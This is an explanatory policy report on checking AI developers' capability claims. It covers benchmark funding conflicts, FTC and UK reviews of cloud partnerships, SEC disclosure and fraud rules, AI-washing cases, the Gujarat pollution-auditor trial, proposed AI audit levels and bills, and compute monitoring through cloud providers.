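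The same caution applies to evaluators' criticism of one another. Surge AI, which sells training data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Surge publishes its own benchmarks, so it gains if developers lose trust in Arena.

### How the two benchmarks work in 2026

Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. The update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the collection, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In 2024, Epoch had estimated that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting. Scores on the old version, including both of o3's, are therefore less reliable than they seemed.

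The errors in the old answer key could also help to detect cheating. A model that repeatedly gave the key's wrong answers would probably have seen the key. Epoch could look for this in its records of past tests.

The new version has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch now states beside the results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and Our World in Data repeats the funding notice where it republishes the scores. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI's newer collection of unsolved problems, has different terms. Developers can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch promises to offer access uniformly and never exclusively. Developers would still be paying for a test of their own models, but none could buy an advantage over the others.

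Chatbot Arena began as a university research project, and Arena is now a business that sells to the developers it ranks. It had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models through the same system that produces its public rankings, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. Sacra, which researches private companies, argues that Arena depends on customers trusting the public leaderboard. That gives Arena a strong reason not to sell higher ranks, and nobody has shown that it sells them. But it has less reason to publish the results of failed model variants from developers that pay for private testing. Its published policy does not list the developers that pay it or the amounts.

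## What the law already makes these companies disclose

Arena is a private company, and no US law requires a benchmark operator to name the developers that pay it. Companies that finance and supply AI developers have more disclosure duties, but most of these concern money, and few cover claims about how good a model is.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The fullest official account of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information for the study. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers about a company's business, practices and relations with other companies, even if it suspects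 no violation.

The FTC has to protect trade secrets, so its staff blacked out many details and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a given term.

| Subject | What FTC staff found, as of September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Equity | The cloud companies held shares in the developers or rights to their profits. Some saw an eventual takeover as possible |
| Revenue shares | Cloud companies received part of the revenue from their partners' models |
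| Spending commitments | Developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud |
| Consultation rights | At least one cloud company could advise its partner, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions |
| Product releases | At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it |
| Sensitive information | At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends |

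Staff called the third of these terms "circular spending". According to public reports, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had reportedly made a first investment of $4 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon.

One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate matters and that different teams negotiated them. Internal documents suggested to agency staff that several of the companies saw investments and cloud commitments as linked. One list of reasons for a partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without an agency that can compel companies to hand over documents.

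The findings on sensitive information matter most for progress claims. A cloud company that sees its partner's weekly revenue can tell whether the partner is exaggerating demand, which the public cannot do. The cloud company can also learn how its partner builds models. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the computing needs of AI. Cloud companies that invest in their partners are therefore well placed to correct a developer's false claim, but they lose money if the correction lowers the developer's value.

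Staff raised three concerns about competition: the partnerships might leave less computing power and talent for other developers, make it costly for a developer to change cloud companies, and give the cloud companies information that rivals lack. Evidence for the first concern included a 2023 document in which a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups. Staff stressed that they had not done a legal or economic analysis of the partnerships.

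Two of the five commissioners objected to this part. Ferguson supported publication but called the discussion of future effects speculation, and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Holyoak agreed, though she valued the more detailed picture of the deals (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025). Their objection is reasonable, since a study of three partnerships can't support predictions about a whole industry, but it doesn't apply to the findings about contract terms.

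The FTC did not ask whether the companies' statements about AI were accurate. Section 6(b) seems broad enough to let it ask, because the tests behind a public claim are part of a company's business practices.

### The British reviews

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships to see whether any amounted to a merger. It closed all three cases for lack of jurisdiction:

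- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024):** Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* therefore left open whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.
- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024):** The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* concluded that Google did not have "material influence", the lowest level of control that counts.
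- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025):** Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, but according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, it had not moved up to actual control. The authority added that this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

The Google case also shows how little a regulator may know. Google and Anthropic first set out some of Google's rights in an October 2022 side letter. The CMA learned of them 18 months later, while examining Amazon.

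### Contracts, shareholders and customers

SpaceX relied on the exemption for ordinary business contracts when the SEC's staff asked about its Anthropic agreement. That exemption does not cover contracts on which a company substantially depends. A company must also file any ordinary contract with a shareholder named in its filing, unless the contract is immaterial in amount or significance (SEC, 2023).

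Anthropic's prospectus names Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power, as shareholders, so Anthropic generally has to file its large contracts with them. Amazon has no matching duty, because Anthropic is not an Amazon shareholder. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so it files nothing. The public can therefore read the contracts when the developer lists its shares, which may be years after it began making progress claims.

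A company can also redact a filed contract without asking the SEC first. Until 2020, it had to show that publication would probably cause competitive harm. Under the test that replaced this one, described in Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* (2020), the company must treat the information as private and the information must not be material. SEC staff can demand the full text and overrule the company. But "material" means material to the filing company's own investors, so Amazon could redact the milestone for a $35 billion payment.

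A separate rule covers dealings of more than $120,000 with "related persons", according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. Related persons are directors, executives, their close relatives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes, so the rule may not cover them. Accounting standards also require an investor to disclose material dealings with a company it can significantly influence. Microsoft has treated OpenAI as such a company in its accounts, but non-voting shares make it easier for Amazon and Google to argue that Anthropic is not one.

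The rule on large customers, which revealed SpaceX's unnamed Customer B, does not cover Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, because the commitment's yearly average is well below 10 percent of Amazon's revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article from October, identifies the general problem that every numerical threshold for reporting a customer or a transaction applies to a single year or a single transaction. The data center company Nscale holds a commitment worth 3,133 times its annual revenue. Companies still have a general duty to report material facts, but that duty leaves much more to their judgment.

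A second article in the series, *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), measured the result by comparing Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. Together, these documents describe 18 relationships.

| Who names the other party | Relationships | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | 4 | Amazon |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion |
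| Neither | 2 | |

Even when both companies report a relationship, their figures can differ. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differ by $15.7 billion. Two companies may properly use different methods or dates, so the gap isn't necessarily an error, but someone who read only one filing would not know about it.

On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Investors had been working with about $70 billion, a figure that came from investors who had adjusted OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's gross reporting. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 8 percent that day, Oracle's fell 6 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent. Cape Fear Advisors searched the filings that these three companies and four others made that day and the next, and found no mention of OpenAI. The timing doesn't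 prove that the report caused the falls, but a private developer's revenue plainly matters to shareholders of its listed suppliers, and the disclosure rules didn't require anyone to file a correct figure.

### Liability for false claims and protection for forecasts

Besides the reporting requirements above, companies must follow rules against false statements, and these can apply to progress claims. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The person suing has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

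SEC Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A developer that runs twenty benchmarks can therefore publish none of them without violating the rule, but publishing only the six it won might violate it if the developer implied that they were typical and investors relied on them.

Buyers of newly listed shares have a stronger remedy, because they can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. SpaceX's claim in its prospectus to have deployed the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" could lead to such a suit because it is a statement of fact, although a buyer would still have to prove it false and material.

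A 1995 law generally protects a listed company from private suits over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, the person suing has to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. This protection makes Elon Musk's prediction that Grok 5 would overtake Claude within three months very hard to challenge in court. It doesn't cover his remark that Grok 4.8 was "not as good", because that remark was about the present.

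This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or cases brought by the SEC. Anthropic warned in such an offering that it "may imminently" see dramatically accelerated progress, so the company has to rely on older case law, which protects forecasts accompanied by specific warnings. Vague praise needs no protection, because courts assume that reasonable investors ignore it. A court would probably treat Jensen Huang's statement that "Agentic AI has arrived" as vague praise.

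| Rule | Does it reach money? | Does it reach progress claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing of material contracts | Yes, apart from redactions | Only if a contract contains a technical milestone |
| Dealings with related persons | Yes | No |
| Large customers | Yes, usually without names | No |
| Liability for misleading statements | Yes | Yes, if the claim is definite, material and false when made |

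Companies take the least legal risk when they make vague claims or predictions. Most of the risk comes from definite statements about the present, which outsiders can use.

### AI-washing cases

*AI washing* means falsely claiming to use AI, or exaggerating what one's AI does. The SEC has brought several AI-washing cases. The FTC brings others under advertising law, which requires a seller to have evidence for an objective claim before making it.

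| Company and regulator | Claim | Proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | Delphia had told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had built no such algorithm | $225,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (SEC, January 2025) | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to step in on the vast majority of orders | An order to stop, with no penalty, partly because of its poor finances |
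| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | The detector was 98 percent accurate | Independent testing found 53 percent on general text | An order to hold evidence for future claims, with no fine |

In the first two cases, the regulator had to establish a simple fact that the company's own people knew, which did not require a theory of how to measure intelligence. The questions were whether Delphia had the algorithm and whether a person had typed in the customer's order.

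Mustafa Suleyman's claim that Microsoft had beaten OpenAI's base model is much harder to judge. Microsoft's model exists, but whether it beat OpenAI's depends on the text used to test them, and OpenAI holds half the evidence needed to check. Specialists have disagreed for years over Google's chip-design method, and a court is unlikely to treat one side of a sincere scientific disagreement as fraud. A regulator would have a stronger case with documents showing that a company's own staff had told it the claim was wrong, as Satrajit Chatterjee alleges happened at Google.

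The Workado case comes closest to a dispute over a capability claim, because the FTC had to compare a claimed accuracy of 98 percent with a test result of 53 percent. But Workado sold its detector, so anyone could test it, while developers don't sell access to most of their base models or internal research systems. The gap between 98 and 53 percent is also hard to defend. If a developer claims that a model scores 25 percent on a hard benchmark and outsiders get 10 percent with less computing power, an honest explanation is much more plausible.

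### Transparency laws for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic have signed. Bills before Congress might add federal duties, but none has passed.

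| | Capabilities | Training compute | Deals with investors that supply compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | No figure required | Not required |
| New York | Similar duties, focused on safety | No figure required | Not required |
| EU code | Developers report on the riskiest models to the EU's AI Office, mostly in confidence | Developers record a figure, which the AI Office can request | Not required |

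The legislators wanted to reduce the danger from AI systems, so, unsurprisingly, they did not require developers to disclose their cloud contracts. A developer must assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but it need not publish how well the model does at mathematics or coding, which is what most customers and investors want to know.

California prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban mainly affects developers that understate what their models can do. A developer that exaggerates its model's programming ability to customers, for example, has not misled anyone about catastrophic risk.

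California's law sets a compute threshold, so outsiders need to know how much compute a company used to train a model to tell whether the law applies. Microsoft probably pretrained MAI-Base-2 with no more than half the threshold amount. But the law also counts later training, which could push the total over the threshold, and Microsoft doesn't have to publish that total.

The EU's AI Office is better placed because it could ask OpenAI how much compute went into GPT-5.6, the figure that outsiders lack when they try to check Suleyman's claim. The office would have to keep the answer confidential, so investors and customers would learn nothing directly. But publishing a false figure would be riskier if the regulator knew the true one.

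### What companies reveal by choice

Disclosure beyond these duties is voluntary and has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information, such as where their training data came from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

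The fall in scores overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company they scored had submitted a report. But several companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Amazon's by 2.

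Training compute, training data and model use were among the subjects companies revealed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a benchmark score comes from memorization.

Amazon and Google, which sold compute, scored in the same middle group as OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not. Selling compute therefore doesn't seem to make a developer unusually secretive, though the index omits Microsoft and Nvidia. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. The paper also discloses that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, which is a possible conflict of interest for the index.

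### When silence is bad news

Some economists would say that customers and investors don't need disclosure laws, because they can draw conclusions from a company's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose models score anywhere from 0 to 100 on a test, with every score equally likely, and each developer can prove its score at no cost. If buyers assume that silent developers average 50, every developer above 50 will publish. Those still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers treat silence as a score of zero.

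The argument holds only if buyers know that the developer has a score, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. If the developer may not have run the test, buyers can't assume that silence means a bad score, so they can't tell developers hiding bad scores from those with none.

Let *p* be the chance that a developer has run the test. Developers publish only if their score is above a cutoff *t*, which is also the score that buyers assume for a silent developer:

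t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Score that buyers assume from silence |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 90 percent | 24 |
| 75 percent | 33 |
| 50 percent | 41 |

If 75 percent of developers have run the test, half of the silent ones never ran it and the other half scored below 33. A silent developer that scored 5 is treated as if it had scored 33. Even a 10 percent chance that a developer has no score to report makes a bad score much easier to hide.

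AI companies fit Dye's version well because outsiders don't know which benchmarks a developer ran privately, how many variants it tried on Chatbot Arena or whether it compared its model with a rival's. Outsiders can infer more from silence on training compute, since every developer knows roughly how much it used. But a developer may keep that figure private because it would help rivals. It is also unclear whether a high or low figure would be bad news, since some readers see a high one as a sign of inefficiency and others see it as a sign of ambition.

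Real buyers may also be too trusting. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information, even when they knew it existed.

Dye's result suggests a modest rule that would require developers to list the tests they ran on a model before release, but not the scores. Buyers would then know which scores a developer had withheld, and Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning would apply again. The rule would reveal few secrets, though developers could evade it by running tests informally or on a slightly different model.

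### A proposal to disclose sales to funded companies

Vipra and Myers West (2023) told the FTC in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* that AI startups often pay for computing power with credits from a large cloud company. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of a developer's shares with credits that cost it $400 million to honor. As the developer uses the credits, the cloud company can record up to $1 billion of revenue, although it has received no cash.

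In *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, Hera Hyeonseo Lee (2026) argues that the SEC should make cloud companies report what share of their cloud revenue comes from companies in which they hold shares, debt or convertible notes, and that it could do so under its existing powers. Lee, a doctoral researcher in sociology, argues that such sales make demand for computing power look larger than it is, and that governments are subsidizing data centers because of this apparent demand.

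The figure that the rule would require can be roughly estimated for Amazon. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about $11 billion a year, and OpenAI's contracts are worth about $17 billion a year if spread over eight years. Together they would make up about 15 percent of Amazon's annualized cloud revenue of $184 billion. Investors can only guess at the actual share, because developers may spend more than the minimum and spending will probably rise over time. A published figure would help them judge how much Amazon gains when it praises AI progress.

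The percentage would not show how much demand is artificial, which is Lee's main concern. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion with a cloud company that owns shares in both. One earned the money from its own customers, and the other received $9 billion of it from the cloud company that year. The rule would count their spending equally. Anthropic is closer to the first developer, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its spending on compute. Regulators could fix this by requiring three figures together: credits used, cash sales to funded companies, and new funding to those companies in the same year.

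The rule would also miss some of the largest cases. SpaceX gets a third of its revenue from Anthropic but is not known to own any of Anthropic. Nvidia sells most of its chips outright, so a rule for cloud companies would leave out most of its sales to companies it finances. The rule would also miss Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio, which are neither shares nor loans. Cloud companies own small stakes in many startups, so the rule would need a minimum stake size to keep these from inflating the figure.

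Lee does not weigh the drawbacks of disclosure. Bookkeeping is probably the smallest, because a cloud company already knows whom it bills and whom it funds. Loss of confidentiality is more serious. If one developer accounts for most of a cloud company's funded sales, as OpenAI probably does at Microsoft, rivals could estimate what that developer spends on compute and use the number when they negotiate with suppliers or set prices. Publishing the figure once a year, as a range and after a delay of some months, would reduce this harm and still show investors whether the share was 5 percent or 30 percent. Some cloud companies might also stop funding sound startups to keep the percentage low, which would be a loss if suppliers judge startups better than banks do.

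The three-figure version seems worth its costs for the largest cloud companies. It would let outsiders measure a conflict of interest that they can now only estimate, though it would not help them check whether any particular progress claim is true.

The SEC is unlikely to adopt it soon. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) opened a review of the SEC's main disclosure rules to cut immaterial information. Lee's article appeared on the day public comments were due. One commissioner has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold for related persons, according to Mondaq. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would simplify the rules on executive pay and amend those on related persons and filed contracts. The FTC could collect the three figures without a new rule by sending another set of 6(b) orders, though it could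 probably publish them only in a form that did not identify the companies.

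## Proposals for independent audits of capability claims

Verifying a progress claim requires an audit. Proposals for auditing AI mostly focus on giving auditors access to private evidence. But auditors also have to report honestly, and the best research on what makes them do so is about factory audits in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. In the part of the system that researchers later studied, each factory chose and paid its own private auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. An auditor could still profit at the lower price by skipping measurements and making up the results.

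Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator. They placed about half of 473 factories under it at random. It changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
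- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those factories too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

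| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Particle readings that the colleges found in that range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

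The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

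Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for bonuses at the same time.

### What carries over to AI

When an AI company hires its own auditor, that auditor could lose a client by reporting bad news, as auditors could under Gujarat's old system. The trial also suggests that professional rules are a weak defense against false reports. Gujarat already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could strike them off for false reports, yet auditors still falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

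Re-checks would be fairly easy to adopt for AI audits. If an auditor falsifies ten results and a second team has a 20 percent chance of repeating each one, the team has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one. An AI model is in one way easier to re-check than a chimney, because a frozen copy does not change between visits. But Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants auditors had to measure. AI has no equivalent list of required tests, so re-checking the published scores would not reveal whether the tests had been chosen to favor the model.

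Gujarat's audits also took place every year, whether or not the factory had good results to report. By contrast, the expert panel on AGI in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was to start work only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

Two features of the trial will be harder to reproduce. First, the regulator acted on bad reports, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. An audit of an AI claim will change little if nothing happens to a company that fails it. Second, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Random assignment is much less effective when there are only three or four auditors to draw from.

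### AVERI's assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and its collaborators, is the most detailed plan for AI. It proposes that outside auditors verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to trust the company.

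| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface, and the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocated compute, and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
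| 3 | Years | All models, training data and detailed compute accounts | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, chips and data centers, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best current practice and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels needed more research. They recommended that all leading developers adopt level 1 and that the most advanced soon adopt level 2.

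Level 2 matters most for progress claims because the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal that the company published only favorable results. But the framework covers misuse, unintended behavior, security and social harms, so it excludes a developer's claim to have trained a model cheaply. Auditors could use similar methods to check such claims if the framework were extended to include them.

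The independence rules are stricter about ownership than about payment. Lead auditors may not hold shares in the company they audit, and audit firms must disclose their financial ties and avoid depending on one client. In other industries, a client becomes a concern when it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few clients. Payment may never depend on the audit's result, but the audited company may pay the auditor below level 3. From level 3, the money must come from someone else. The paper lists insurers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy as possible sources, and calls for research without choosing among them.

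This leaves companies free to pay their auditors at levels 1 and 2, the levels they will use first. Even with a flat fee, an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks is a proposed "auditor of auditors" that could examine past audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is modeled on the US board that inspects accounting firms.

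The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or redacted version that gave the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. A finding would lapse once the company materially changed the system. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, which could rule out terms like those that kept Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

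Several people who wrote the paper work for organizations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if audits became common. Developers and legislators should therefore get a second opinion on how much auditing they need, though this conflict of interest is no reason to reject the levels.

### The White House accord

A voluntary accord may provide work for the first large group of AI auditors. President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House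 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses the date faces no penalty. Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Companies have only four weeks to choose one, so they will probably turn to organizations they already work with. Microsoft and Amazon, both dual-role companies, are not among the six.

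A coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for more on 16 September, arguing in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), that audits of AI models "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". The coalition did not say who should choose or pay the auditors, though the Gujarat evidence suggests that this largely determines whether they are independent.

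### Government evaluators and the three bills

Three serious proposals are before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would do the testing.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
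|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval first | The model has to meet government standards, and the government could block it |
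| Status on 4 December 2026 | Proposed, with no formal Republican backer | Proposed, with no Republican backer | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards for independent audits and other duties to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised bill.

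The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November that included civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, by which time, at the current rate of progress, developers would have replaced today's models several times.

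Government evaluators do not need a developer's business, so they avoid the central problem in Gujarat. If they worked inside the company, they could also test models before staff began using them and judge claims that outsiders can't test, such as Anthropic's warning that AI may soon dramatically accelerate its own research. But evaluators who share an office with developers for years may come to see things their way or hope to work for them. Rotating the evaluators and having a separate team repeat some of their tests would reduce this risk.

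A government may also be reluctant to announce that a model is worse than advertised if it wants its country's companies to lead in AI or buys their products. Brundage and colleagues note that governments rarely publish their assessments, though the UK's AI Security Institute is a partial exception. All three American proposals, like California's law, focus on danger, so an evaluator might have no duty to report an exaggerated performance claim.

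Verification organizations could probably be set up faster than a large government testing body, and competition might improve their methods. But if developers could choose among them, the more lenient ones would win business. Assigning the organizations to developers at random and paying them from a common fund would fit either the FRONTIER Act or the MONITOR Act, and would do more for accuracy than another disclosure form.

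### Testing by rivals

A rival developer has the skill to test a model and no wish to make it look better than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic tried such testing on a small scale in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. In 2026, they negotiated a broader agreement and had begun drafting contracts, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a news program as saying that "the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons".

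Ehsan suggests several possible reasons the talks ended. A tester learns where its rival's model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also be damaging evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it caused harm. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". These reasons are plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed them.

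Liability would matter less for a claim about performance than for one about danger, but a rival would be more tempted to bias the result, since it would lose sales by reporting that a competitor's model was excellent. Two companies that tested each other every year might also become lenient with each other. Rivals are best used to find errors, and a neutral evaluator should decide whether each error is real. Pairing companies at random from a larger group would make it harder for any two to trade favors.

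Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", had interests in the outcome. Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic, while Musk's SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic. Their companies would benefit if customers trusted these developers more, but as competitors they would also benefit from bad test results.

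### Cloud companies as checkers

Training a leading model takes so many chips that a developer can hardly hide the work from the company that owns them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that governments have cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify some of what they do and cut off those that break the rules. In January of that year, the US Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report some of their large training runs.

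Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), a policy paper, recommends that providers identify who is obtaining very large amounts of compute and who ultimately controls it, and look for signs of "compromise, evasion, or serious misuse". It also proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release, in addition to testing by the developer and qualified outsiders.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. Heim and colleagues argue that the company can also tell training from everyday use without reading the customer's data, because chips in training exchange results constantly for weeks, while user traffic rises and falls with the time of day.

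The bill sets an upper limit on the compute a customer used, but the exact amount depends on how hard the chips worked. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, each with a top speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

20,000 × 5.18 million seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

At 20 percent of top speed, the run would use 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50 percent it would use 1.3 × 10²⁶. California's transparency law applies above 10²⁶ operations, so the computing bill alone would not show whether the run crossed the threshold. Measuring power use or chip activity would narrow the range.

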